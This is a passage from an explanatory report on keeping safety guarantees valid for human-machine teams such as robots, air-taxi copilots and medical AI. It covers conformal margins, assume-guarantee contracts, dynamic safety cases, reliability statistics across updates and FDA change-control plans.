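In the other experiment, one simulated drone flew among five others. The first round showed that a margin of 1.31 metres would have been enough. With κ at 0.6 and a starting margin of 8 metres, the next margin was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. By the fifth update, the margin was about 1.02 metres, and the drone made faster progress towards its goal.

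This result is encouraging but does not test the convergence proof, because κ was well above 1/3. The margin may have settled because it was mostly shrinking. For shrinking steps alone, the factor is 2κ / (1 + κ), which is 0.75 here. The experiment also cannot show that the allowance prevents collisions, because no collisions occurred under any of the four methods tested. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the changes.

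The guarantee is also weaker for all five drones together than for each one alone. The margin was the largest of five, each meant to cover one drone in at least 90% of runs. This guarantees only that all five stay within their regions in at least 50% of runs, although the measured share stayed above 90%.

Other simulations suggest that ignoring reactions is dangerous. When Cherenson and Panagou removed the allowance for reactions from their method in a test with 24 robots, coverage fell below its 90% target and fewer robots avoided collisions. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic simulated people, whose behaviour comes from models trained on real pedestrian data. The robot widens its margin when a person's behaviour is uncertain, and it had fewer collisions than the comparison methods.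 But the pedestrian data did not come from people getting used to that robot.

Some adaptive methods do without κ by widening the margin after misses and narrowing it after successes. Gonzales and colleagues point out that a related method guarantees only the average rate of violations over time. If a robot is allowed to fail in 5% of 1,000 encounters, all 50 failures could come in the first days after an update, when people are least used to its new behaviour.

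### Worst-case bounds on human motion

Engineers can avoid predicting people's reactions by assuming that anyone may move in any direction at up to some maximum speed. Suppose people near a robot move at no more than 2 metres per second, and the robot needs 1 second and 0.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking whenever somebody comes within 2.5 metres, it will stop before anyone can touch it. This holds however people react to the robot, as long as nobody moves faster than the assumed maximum.

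This is a much stronger guarantee than 90% coverage, but it severely restricts the robot. The robot could not pass anyone in a corridor 2.5 metres wide. To plan a path 5 seconds ahead that was safe whatever people did, it would need 10 metres of space around each person. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider such bounds overly conservative, and Gonzales and colleagues consider them impractical around people because human behaviour is complex and hard to bound.

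These criticisms are fair for a fast car among pedestrians, but less so for a slow robot, which might stop in 0.2 seconds and need less than half a metre of clearance. A robot could also combine the two approaches, using a conformal margin to choose its ordinary route and a worst-case bound to decide when it must brake. A mistake about people's habits would then usually delay the robot rather than injure someone.

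The bound on people's speed has to come from how fast they can physically move. If engineers use the fastest speed they have observed, the bound could fail when somebody runs to an emergency.

### Contracts between a pilot and a copilot

A pilot and an automated copilot mainly exchange warnings and decisions and, like many human-machine teams, have no distance to maintain between them. Engineers can describe such a team with assume-guarantee contracts, which state what each side assumes about the other and what it guarantees in return. Software then checks whether the team is safe if both sides keep their contracts.

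*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to an air taxi in two scenarios. In one, tall buildings make GPS unreliable. The copilot detects that GPS doesn't match two other position sensors and warns the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, and the copilot suggests other places to land.

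The researchers first built an architecture model of the pilot, the copilot, the sensors and the information that passes between them. They used it to prove nine properties of the team, given the contracts. One was that the copilot must not switch to another sensor if the pilot disagrees that the one in use is unreliable. They then translated the copilot's rules into a form for model checking, in which software searches a model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a requirement. They ran 24 checks for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing.

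The modelling, checks and simulations uncovered nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. The copilot could recommend switching to another sensor without checking that it was reliable, and it could set the throttle above its maximum. One error was in the pilot's contract, where the choice of a landing place came one time step too late. Two were in the translation. Finding such errors before anybody flies is useful even if the final proof is incomplete.

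The proof has gaps. Several requirements in the architecture model had no exact equivalent in the model checker, so the researchers checked the nearest version. More importantly, they acknowledge that engineers cannot really place requirements on a human. The pilot's "guarantees" are expectations, such as that she responds to every warning about a sensor. The interface can enforce some of them, for example by disabling the button for aborting a landing except during the landing phase, but it cannot make a busy pilot respond to a warning.

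Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, examined what happens if the pilot doesn't respond. Two team requirements failed. One stated that the pilot responds, and the other was meant to prevent an unreliable sensor from staying in use without good reason. The verification software found a two-step counterexample in which the pilot gave no answer and the faulty sensor remained in use although a reliable one was available. In their simulations, the automated copilot can switch sensors by itself if the pilot has not answered within 5 seconds and the error has reached a safety threshold.

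This copilot also learns when to warn the pilot. It always warns her when a sensor error is serious and never when the error is normal. For errors in between, warnings become more likely when she accepts them and less likely when she rejects them. A pilot who dismisses warnings out of habit could therefore teach the copilot to stop giving them for these errors. The fixed rule for serious errors limits the harm, and using such rules to limit what a machine can learn seems a sensible way to make it easier to verify as it changes.

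Ganeriwala and colleagues left the learning process out of the architecture model, and they tested it with a scripted pilot whose preferences never changed. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the project proved each of the copilot's requirements for a version that learns a warning threshold. These results are good evidence about the machine's side of the contract, but not about how pilots would adapt to the machine.

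### Quick reactions and slow learning

A person can react to a robot within a second and also learn over months how it usually behaves. For example, hospital staff may learn that a robot always stops and begin to cut in front of it.

The iterative method allows for quick reactions, but its proof assumes that people always respond to the same plan in the same way. The allowance depends only on how much the plan changes, so it is zero once the margin and plan have settled, even if staff are still becoming bolder. If engineers keep recording, the next update will reflect the new behaviour, but the robot will use the old margin until then. Repeated encounters with the same few people are also not independent, so 1,000 recordings of 20 nurses contain less information than the formula assumes.

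Engineers could add a separate allowance for learning. In the earlier example, if people's paths might drift by up to 0.1 metres between recordings, the new margin would be (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.12 metres instead of 1.04. Engineers would have to estimate the drift by observing real staff over a long period. Mahrous and Di Pietro's theory does not account for learning either, because behaviour in their model depends only on the current predictor, not on habits formed under earlier ones.

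| Guarantee | Covers quick reactions? | Covers learning over months? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal margin | Only under the policy that produced the data | No |
| Iterative updates | Yes, if κ is high enough | No, though new recordings catch up later |
| Worst-case bound | Yes | Yes, if it reflects physical limits |
| Contract | Only for the responses it describes | Only while people still meet its terms |

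Contracts can fail over time without any visible breach. A pilot who has seen hundreds of correct warnings may press "agree" without looking at the sensors. She answers in time, so every condition in the proof still holds, but she no longer provides an independent check.

### Whether such guarantees are worth having

Proofs based on such crude models may show little about real people. The simulated pedestrian is a point that moves away from a car, and the modelled pilot does little more than answer warnings, abort a landing and choose another place to land. Neither gets tired, misunderstands a signal or copies a colleague. A proof about them could give a hospital or airline false confidence, especially if the assumptions appear only in an appendix that readers may skip.

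A guarantee with a stated assumption doesn't prove that the real team is safe, but it is still useful if somebody monitors the assumption after deployment. Suppose a robot's margin should cover at least 90% of encounters, but people leave the predicted region in 20 of the next 100. If the guarantee still held and encounters were independent, 20 or more such cases would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so the engineers should restore a larger margin and investigate. Without a stated limit, they might have blamed the 20 cases on careless pedestrians.

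This defence works best when the assumption is easier to check than safety itself. Engineers can log how fast people walk or how long a pilot takes to respond. κ is much harder to check, because they would have to see how people react to policies the robot has not used yet. Engineers could plant false warnings in a simulator to see whether a pilot still looks at the sensors before she agrees.

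## Keeping the safety case valid after deployment

A simulator test with false warnings shows only how pilots behave around the time they take it. To keep a safety case valid for years, somebody has to repeat such tests, compare the results with a limit and have the authority to act on them. After each change, engineers also have to decide how much of their old evidence still applies.

### Monitoring an assumption about people

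Monitoring cannot fix an assumption that was unreasonable from the start. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which requires drivers to stay vigilant while the system does most of the driving, and asks whether research on human performance supports this requirement. The Volvo drivers who became distracted within weeks suggest that people often don't stay vigilant. Monitoring is more useful for an assumption that was true at first but may not stay true.

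Suppose the safety case for the runway assistant assumes that controllers notice a wrong recommendation within ten seconds. In tests before deployment they did so 95% of the time, and the team's risk remains acceptable as long as the share stays above 85%. The airport could monitor the assumption like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | How many of 100 wrong orders, shown in simulator sessions each quarter, controllers reject or question within 10 seconds |
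| Limits | Below 93, investigate; below 90, act |
| Owner | The head of tower operations |
| Review date | The first week of each quarter, and before any update goes live |
| Action below 90 | Switch off recommendations at busy times, reopen the claim, retrain the controllers and test them again |

The tests take place in a simulator because planting wrong orders in live traffic would be dangerous. The sessions should also include sound orders, to reveal controllers who question everything. A hospital could more safely plant test cases in its ordinary work.

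The limits allow for chance variation. If controllers still notice 95% of wrong orders, they will score below 90 in about 1% of quarters and below 93 in about 13%. If the true rate falls to 85%, a single quarter's test has about a 90% chance of triggering action. These figures assume that the 100 tests are independent, which is optimistic if the same 20 controllers take them all.

The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* uses two limits in its guidance on when clinicians should take over from an AI. The AI may cross the soft limit, which is a sign that a handover may be coming, but it must never cross the hard limit. The guidance also recommends checking often enough for clinicians to stay aware of the situation, but not so often that the work becomes inefficient.

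The owner should be someone who can switch the assistant off without asking permission. A manager whose bonus depends on how many flights the runway handles would be a poor choice, because the action taken below 90 slows traffic.

### Linking claims to live data

A real safety case may contain dozens of such assumptions, too many for one person to track on paper. A dynamic safety case links its claims to operational data so people can tell when a claim may no longer hold. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) describes the idea with an example from aviation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators, measures for monitoring whether particular claims remain valid.

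Keeping the safety case valid is part of through-life assurance, the practice of maintaining confidence in a system from design to disposal. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the safety case as a living document that engineers review and reissue after each design change. Under its approach, engineers also compare the risk of updating with the risk of not updating. Not updating can be riskier if the current version has a critical flaw.

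In November 2025, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, proposed a framework that joins design, operation and later changes in one process:

1. Engineers label each claim with the condition to monitor, a limit and the estimated cost of replacing its evidence.
2. During operation, software compares live data with these conditions. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim drops below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened.
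3. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers collect the changes, logs and incident reports and classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
4. They replace the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, choosing the order by cost and by importance to safety. Software can rerun the cheap checks, while people handle the difficult ones.
5. They close each claim with its new evidence and a new version number, and restore or adjust its limits.

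The demonstration covered only the design stage. It used an example robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility, slows down when radiation is high and stops when it is critical. One tool checked the robot's possible behaviours against its rules, and another calculated probabilities, such as the chance of the robot entering a forbidden area. When the second tool's results changed, a plugin rewrote the matching part of the safety case. Engineers still had to link the first tool's results and add the monitoring labels by hand. Monitoring during operation and managing updates are future work.

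People have almost no influence in this example. Once the robot is in its cautious or emergency mode, it ignores the operator's commands, and the checks confirmed that she could not override it. This blocks helpful commands as well as mistaken ones. In an emergency the robot stops and waits for recovery, so a full safety case would need claims about the people who recover it. The framework is a sensible way to organise the work, but there is no evidence yet that it detects human drift in time.

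Confidence scores also need care. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A component that detects cones had found 2,334 of them in testing and missed 106. Its uncertainty score was

2 / (2,334 + 106 + 2) ≈ 0.0008.

This looks almost certain, but the formula uses only the number of cones, not whether the test images resembled real ones. The method therefore adds uncertainty for the quality of the data, and somebody has to judge how much. The controllers' simulator results need a similar allowance, because controllers know they are in a simulator.

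With many monitors, false alarms are also common. If 50 assumptions each have a 1% chance of a false alarm per quarter, about 39% of quarters will have at least one. At 5% each, the figure rises to 92%, and reviewers might start closing alerts without reading them. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) relies on people rather than software to assess what a flagged change means, because they understand the safety case and know why the monitor exists.

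### Finding assumptions nobody wrote down

Software can monitor only the assumptions that somebody has recorded, and assumptions about people often go unrecorded. *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a process for finding them. Assessors use two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram, to examine how characteristics of the design help people anticipate events and stay in control in a variety of scenarios. This exposes claims about human interaction, and the assessors document the context in which each claim holds.

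In one scenario for the runway assistant, a pilot might slow down on approach. If the screen gives no sign that the assistant is about to change the order, the controller can't prepare for it, and the claim that she stays ahead of the traffic is doubtful. In another scenario, a controller might take over in the middle of a change, and a screen that supports the first controller well could support this one badly.

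Assessors repeat the process on a schedule to update the evidence in the safety case, and also between scheduled reviews when there are signs that the case may need revision. At the airport, these signs could include a run of late rejections, a new workaround or a complaint that the assistant has become unpredictable. Scheduled reviews are better at catching slow drift, which may never produce a clear sign. A sudden change, such as a new staffing pattern, shouldn't have to wait for the next scheduled review.

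The process assesses whether a design supports anticipation, not whether controllers actually anticipate. Lenient assessors could approve a confusing screen, as with the HAIKU project's questions. The resulting claims therefore need their own measures and limits, like the ten-second assumption.

### What a run without failures is worth

The most direct evidence about a deployed team is its record. Suppose it has met n demands without a failure. If its failure rate is p and the demands are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

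(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

Showing a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. A team that meets 5,000 demands a month would need six months. If the maker updates the software every month and each version must be assessed on its own record, the lowest bound each version can reach is 3 / 5,000, or 6 in 10,000.

Even a team with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 demands. After one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n, so the team needs about 47,000 demands in total to support the same claim.

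*A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* points out that calculations like this assume that testers detect every failure and that the demands represent real use. If a hospital discovers only half of its team's failures, the bound doubles. Missed cancers may take two years to appear, so a month with no known failures may still have had some.

It is also doubtful that the demands are independent. If they came in batches of ten nearly identical cases, 30,000 of them would provide only about as much evidence as 3,000 independent ones, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows assessors how to include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see how much those doubts change the result.

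Freezing the software doesn't keep the safety case valid if the people using it change their behavior. Suppose the runway assistant makes unsafe recommendations at the same rate for six months, but controllers go from missing 10% of them to missing 40%. The team's failure rate is then four times as high, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 that was correct at the start would have to rise to 4 in 10,000.

This is easy to miss in the record. If the failure rate may differ from month to month, a run of 30,000 demands without a failure bounds only the average rate over the six months. Nearly all of the risk could be in the last month, so the bound on the current rate is still 6 in 10,000. To use the whole count, the airport has to show that its controllers were about as careful in June as in January. The quarterly simulator tests could provide that evidence.

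A machine that learns online and adjusts itself after every case may meet only one demand per version, which is too few to demonstrate that version's reliability statistically. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, notes that assuring a continuously learning system would require showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this likely to be infeasible in most cases and mostly assumes that systems stop learning before deployment.

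A safety case needs less evidence at first if it initially claims less. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests of a new type of aircraft need only support predictions for, say, the first six months with a small fleet, rather than for its whole working life. Experience from those months then supports predictions for the next six with a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes managing the rollout of new systems this way, so that the risk stays acceptable while evidence accumulates.

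If a team meets 5,000 demands in a month without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next month could still be three. Expanding at once to ten similar sites could mean 30 failures a month, so it would be safer to add one or two. Each update or change in how people work could also interrupt this gradual expansion.

### Carrying evidence to a new version

Under standard statistical methods, any change to a system or its use invalidates the earlier operating record (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022, *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*). Discarding that record seems wasteful when an update only fixes one known fault, but reusing all of it would be reckless because some fixes introduce new faults.

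An assessor using Bayesian methods starts with a prior, which gives probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new system. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that she can defend, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this to a new version that is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose the assessor knows the old version's failure rate, p, and has confidence c that the new version's rate is no higher. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new version is

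c × p + (1 − c).

With p at 1 in 10,000 and c at 99%, this is about 1 in 100. It is so high because the remaining 1% has to allow for the possibility that the new version fails every time.

A little testing removes most of this pessimism. After 5,000 demands without a failure, the same reasoning gives a worst-case expected failure rate of about 1.01 in 10,000, because a very bad version would almost certainly have failed by then and a slightly worse one adds little to the average. A month of operation is therefore much more useful than the 3/n rule implies, but only because the assessor knew the old failure rate exactly, which Littlewood and colleagues call an unrealistic amount of knowledge.

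They also show that starting with the old version's prior and updating it with the new version's tests is too optimistic, even though it seems cautious when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 demands. After 5,000 demands without a failure, this prior gives an expected failure rate of about 0.7 in 100,000. If the update had made the fault cause failures one-fifth as often, the expected rate after the same tests should be 5.4 in 100,000. Because the remaining fault causes failures less often, it is harder to find, and passing the tests is weaker evidence that it is absent.

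An old version's long record of safe operation can even reduce confidence in its replacement. Suppose an assessor knows that products built with a newer method are usually at least as safe as those built with an older one. If an old product proves exceptionally safe, it may be one of the exceptions that are safer than their replacements. In an example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, confidence in the replacement began to fall after the old system had handled about 500 million demands without a failure.

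They avoid this with a stronger assumption, called unconditional improvement. The new system must have a high probability of being no worse than the old one, and that probability must be the same however safe the old one was. This is reasonable if, for example, engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the machine, because the new system should then fail only in cases where the old one would have failed.

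Evidence from the old version can greatly reduce how much failure-free operation the new version needs. Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and the assessor is initially 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Without evidence from the old version, the new version would need to handle about 17,300 demands without a failure to bring the worst-case confidence in the claim to 95%. If the old version has an extremely long failure-free record and the probability of unconditional improvement is 95%, that confidence is about 95% from the first day.

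For a human-machine team, however, the assumption is much harder to defend. Adding a monitor to a machine may remove failures without introducing any, but people who know about the monitor may check the machine less, so the new team could fail in cases where the old one would have succeeded. In the earlier example of an updated tool, the machine made fewer errors but users missed more of them. An engineer who was 95% sure that the software had improved could have been right even if the team had not improved. Any estimate of the probability that the team has improved has to be based partly on tests with people who have used the old version.

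Evidence can also lose value when only the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the situations it meets in winter and 9% in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 failure-free situations in summer, the worst-case confidence that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 situations is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9%.

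Evidence from 1,000 old situations can replace evidence from an estimated 120 new ones. Each further old situation helps less, because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how far old evidence can raise confidence. The method assumes that the vehicle's software stays fixed, and extending it to updates is future work. The 90% figure is also a judgement, which the weather and traffic data support but do not determine.

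### Retesting only what changed

Unlike statistical methods, which carry over a number, the York researchers' transfer assurance carries over parts of the safety argument. Picardi and colleagues start from York's existing method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Repeating the whole method after each retraining takes a lot of work, so they propose repeating only the parts that a change affects.

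One approach begins by deriving monitors from the evidence, assumptions and context in the safety case. In one example, a classifier is right 87% of the time and meets a certain kind of object once every 10 hours, so on average it would misclassify one every 77 hours. If these objects became five times as common, it would misclassify one about every 15 hours, even though its accuracy had not changed. A monitor that counts these objects would trigger a review.

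People then assess the impact and choose a response. Restricting where the system operates could be enough, without retraining the model. If they do retrain it, they can use transfer learning, which keeps parts of the model fixed and trains the rest on new data. The evidence about the old data and the fixed parts might then remain valid. Engineers would check the new data, retest the model where necessary and update the monitors.

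After partly retraining a model, engineers could save a lot of work by retesting only the affected behaviour, if they could tell which behaviour that was. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that even small changes in the training data can have unpredictable effects, and in 2023 they did not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns in stages. Even if the maker freezes most of the model, the retrained part can change any of its answers, so the maker should still rerun all the old test cases.

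Claims about people are hard to carry over when the system changes. An engineer might retrain a small part of the detection tool and reasonably keep the evidence about its image quality checks. But if the tool now marks fewer healthy areas, radiologists may trust all of its output more. Even a small technical change could therefore mean that the part of the safety case describing their behaviour needs more new evidence than any other part.

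### How monitoring can miss growing risk

Serious harm may be too rare to monitor directly. Suppose a team meets 60,000 demands a year and causes serious harm once per 100,000 demands. If the rate triples, the expected number of cases rises from 0.6 a year to 1.8. An alarm set to go off at three cases in a year would have about a 73% chance of missing the change in the first year. Pooling data from many sites helps, but teams at different sites may have different habits and software versions.

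Engineers monitor events that tend to come before harm. Picardi and colleagues suggest counting a self-driving car's emergency stops, or how often it hands control back to the driver, both of which are more common than crashes. A sudden rise is a good reason to investigate. A fall is harder to interpret, because a car that has become worse at recognising danger may also brake and hand over less often.

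Measures of human performance can also improve for bad reasons. Suppose controllers noticed 96 of 100 wrong orders last year, in 6 seconds on average. This year they notice only 85 of 100, mostly obvious ones, in 4 seconds. The average time has improved, but almost four times as many wrong orders go unnoticed. The ten-second measure therefore has to count wrong orders that nobody notices.

The correct answer is often unavailable during operation, so engineers may check whether separate sources agree instead. Picardi and colleagues describe a drone with several image channels. If three channels give the same answer, a fourth should agree 98% of the time, and a drop in agreement could indicate a problem. The same check works for a radiologist and a detection tool only if the radiologist records her answer before seeing the tool's, because agreement also rises when she copies the tool.

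Safety cases also decay because nobody maintains them. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that maintenance is mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and that analyses tend to overestimate how much a change affects. If every small change reopens half the claims, engineers will be tempted to postpone the review. Even routine reviews take time. Spending two hours on each of 50 assumptions every quarter takes 400 hours a year, close to a quarter of one engineer's working time.

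Staff turnover adds to the problem, because a new engineer may not know why a limit was set at 90 or what doubts her predecessor had. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose recording each reason to doubt a claim on a standard card. Each card lists the doubt, who raised it and when, why it matters, where it applies, and how engineers dealt with it, including what should make them reconsider. They based the cards on 46 publications and tried them on two systems, but have not yet tested them with users.

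The cards could save a new engineer weeks of work, but they also need maintaining. If nobody reviews an assumption by its due date, the claim it supports should count as reopened, and the owner should have to justify continued use of the machine. Neglecting the safety case would then inconvenience the owner before it could lead to harm.

### The people being watched

Checking the safety case's assumptions about people requires monitoring them at work, and they may reasonably object. Records of a controller's response times could influence her pay or promotion. A log of who overrode the machine could make staff afraid to override it, which would damage the behaviour that the safety case depends on. If people were punished for reporting mistakes, fewer would report them, and the drop in reports would look like an improvement in safety.

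There are often too few tests to judge individuals anyway. If 20 controllers share the 100 tests, each takes five per quarter. A controller who notices 95% of wrong orders will miss at least one of the five in about 23% of quarters. Disciplining her for that would be unfair and would teach her colleagues to treat the tests as a threat.

Reporting only the team's total protects privacy but can hide a serious problem. If 19 controllers notice 97% of wrong orders and one notices 50%, the average is still about 95%. A reasonable compromise is to have a trainer outside the management line see individual results over a full year, offer help privately and pass on only the totals. Staff representatives should agree in advance on what the employer records, how long it keeps the data and when a manager may see a name. A narrow exception should cover a controller who remains unsafe after retraining.

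Collecting less data also has a drawback, because the assessor must allow for what she doesn't know. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a conservative way to do this for vehicles. If two failures have occurred but their types are uncertain, the assessor calculates the confidence for each possible combination of types and uses the lowest. An airport that agreed not to record why controllers rejected recommendations could do the same and assume the least favourable reason. Its safety case would support a weaker claim, so it might have to handle fewer flights or keep a second controller on duty.

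## How regulators certify a system that keeps changing

An airport can reopen its own safety case when controllers start to behave differently, but an outside authority often decides whether the airport may use the machine at all. That approval normally covers one version of the machine under stated conditions. If the maker releases an update every few months, the authority must either review each one, which is slow, or accept changes it has not examined individually.

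Authorities can deal with this in four ways:

- freeze the approved version and recertify each significant change;
- approve a range of changes in advance;
- widen or narrow the permitted uses as evidence arrives;
- complete part of the certification while the system is running.

*AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, notes that makers still generally lock their models after authorisation, although the models could go on learning. Locking a model makes it clear which version the evidence describes, but patients may have to wait for a fix while the regulator reviews it.

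### Widening and narrowing the permitted uses

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators certify each use of a system for a specific context, such as delivering parcels by drone in a suburb, and keep revising the list of certified uses and contexts. In the paper's example, a drone that loses its wireless connection must land wherever it is, and it could land on a delivery robot. Such a landing is more likely in a city, where concrete buildings weaken the signal.

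Suppose the drone loses its connection on 1 in 1,000 suburban flights and 1 in 50 city flights, and the robot is underneath 2% of the time. The drone would land on the robot once in 50,000 suburban flights and once in 2,500 city flights. A regulator that accepts at most one such landing in 20,000 flights could allow suburban deliveries and refuse city ones. The designers might later get permission for city deliveries by making the drone land only on certain roofs.

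Testing has three stages. In the laboratory, engineers check that the parts work together and build a model of the system. In transitional testing, they deliberately put the system in difficult real situations to find out where it fails. In confirmatory testing, the system operates under the certified conditions with close monitoring, which the regulator gradually relaxes. A system can return to an earlier stage. Bakirtzis and colleagues expect some problems with people to appear only in confirmatory testing, because even when a machine works exactly as designed, the definition of success built into it can differ from that of its untrained users.

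Proponents of certifying a changing system in stages cite drug approval as proof that the idea can work. The comparison is useful but limited, because a drug's composition stays the same after approval. California's rules for driverless cars are a closer match. The state issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. A fuller process, in which engineers revise a formal model of the system alongside its permissions, is still a proposal.

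A permission is also harder to withdraw once people depend on the machine. A hospital that dropped its second reader after buying a detection tool may not be able to hire another reader within a week.

### Checking behaviour as it happens

Just-in-time certification, which Rushby proposed in 2007, leaves part of the assessment until the system is running. Eder and colleagues considered how it might work for factory robots that learn from demonstrations:

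1. Before deployment, engineers write the safety requirements in a form that software can check.
2. They derive a monitor from these requirements.
3. A worker teaches the robot a new task.
4. The monitor checks the robot's behaviour as it works and prevents anything that would break a requirement.

Suppose one requirement limits the robot's arm to 0.25 metres per second whenever somebody is within half a metre. The engineers don't need to know which tasks workers will teach the robot, because the monitor only has to check what it is doing now. In a more ambitious version, software would also generate new monitors during operation.

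Factories already use a simple form of this. The international specification for collaborative robots, which was a draft when Eder and colleagues wrote, covers systems that track the distance between robot and worker or detect contact. But engineers set the limits in advance, so using them falls well short of certifying a newly learned task.

A run-time monitor can enforce only what it can measure. It can slow a robot arm near somebody's hand, but it cannot detect whether a radiologist has really examined the whole scan. Workers may also take more risks once they trust the monitor. Eder and colleagues are right to treat run-time checks as an addition to conventional assessment.

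### Medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has put advance approval into practice. A law of December 2022 lets it authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance, issued in August 2025. It recommends that a plan cover the changes, the methods and the expected impact. The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes these parts in detail:

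- The description of modifications lists each change, how often the maker expects to make it, whether it happens automatically, and whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release it.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative impact.

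A maker without an authorised plan generally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the device's intended use. If it has a plan, it needs a new review only for significant changes that are not in the plan or that it makes differently from how the plan describes. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan can face seizure of the device or an injunction.

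The FDA's invented examples show when a device retrained under its plan still needs a new review. In one, a maker retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, as its plan allows, and finds that the new model can also predict when a patient will become unstable. The maker needs a new review before it can advertise this ability. In another, a maker retrains its ventilator software but has to test it against a different standard of correct answers. It also needs a new review, even though its plan listed the retraining.

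A plan can even cover a device that updates itself. The FDA recommends that makers set clear boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency early.

The FDA also recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original, because small losses can add up. If each version were allowed to detect 2 percentage points fewer cancers than the one before, ten updates could lose 20 points and still pass every comparison with the previous version. A comparison with the original would reveal the total loss.

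### One planned change, step by step

In August 2025, FDA (2025) cleared a version of MammoScreen BD with a plan for two changes. This software, from the French company Therapixel, sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. One planned change is to retrain it for images from Siemens machines:

1. Therapixel retrains the model on Siemens images and tests it on images from sources it has not used for training.
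2. It measures agreement with the correct categories using weighted kappa, a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Larger disagreements count more heavily.
3. The model passes if the lower end of the score's 95% confidence interval is above 0.85.
4. Therapixel updates the user guide and emails customers at least two weeks before the change. Its support team contacts them about training if necessary, and they can opt out during those two weeks.
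5. After the release, it compares the mix of density categories at customers' sites with a reference mix and investigates any deviation.

For images from GE machines, which the FDA cleared in the same decision, the score was 0.93 with an interval of about 0.91 to 0.95. The same result on Siemens images would pass, but a score of 0.88 with an interval of 0.84 to 0.92 would fail.

The pass mark is clear, and the manufacturer cannot change it after seeing the results, but the test covers only the software. A radiologist who has used MammoScreen BD with GE images for a year may trust it just as much with Siemens images, where its errors could be different, and the test would not show whether she catches them. The monitoring could also miss errors. If the new version wrongly moved 5% of women up a category and another 5% from that category down to the original one, the overall mix of categories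 would look the same.

Testing the software alone may be enough for this tool, because a radiologist can judge density herself from the same image. Such testing would be much less convincing for a tool that marks possible cancers. In its guidance, the FDA suggests that makers consider whether users need to take part in a test, whether a change affects clinical usability, and how an update affects existing users. So the maker has to show that people can still use the device safely, but does not automatically have to test it with experienced users.

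The right to opt out gives hospitals some control, although, like a staged rollout, it can leave two versions in use.

### A change already made under a plan

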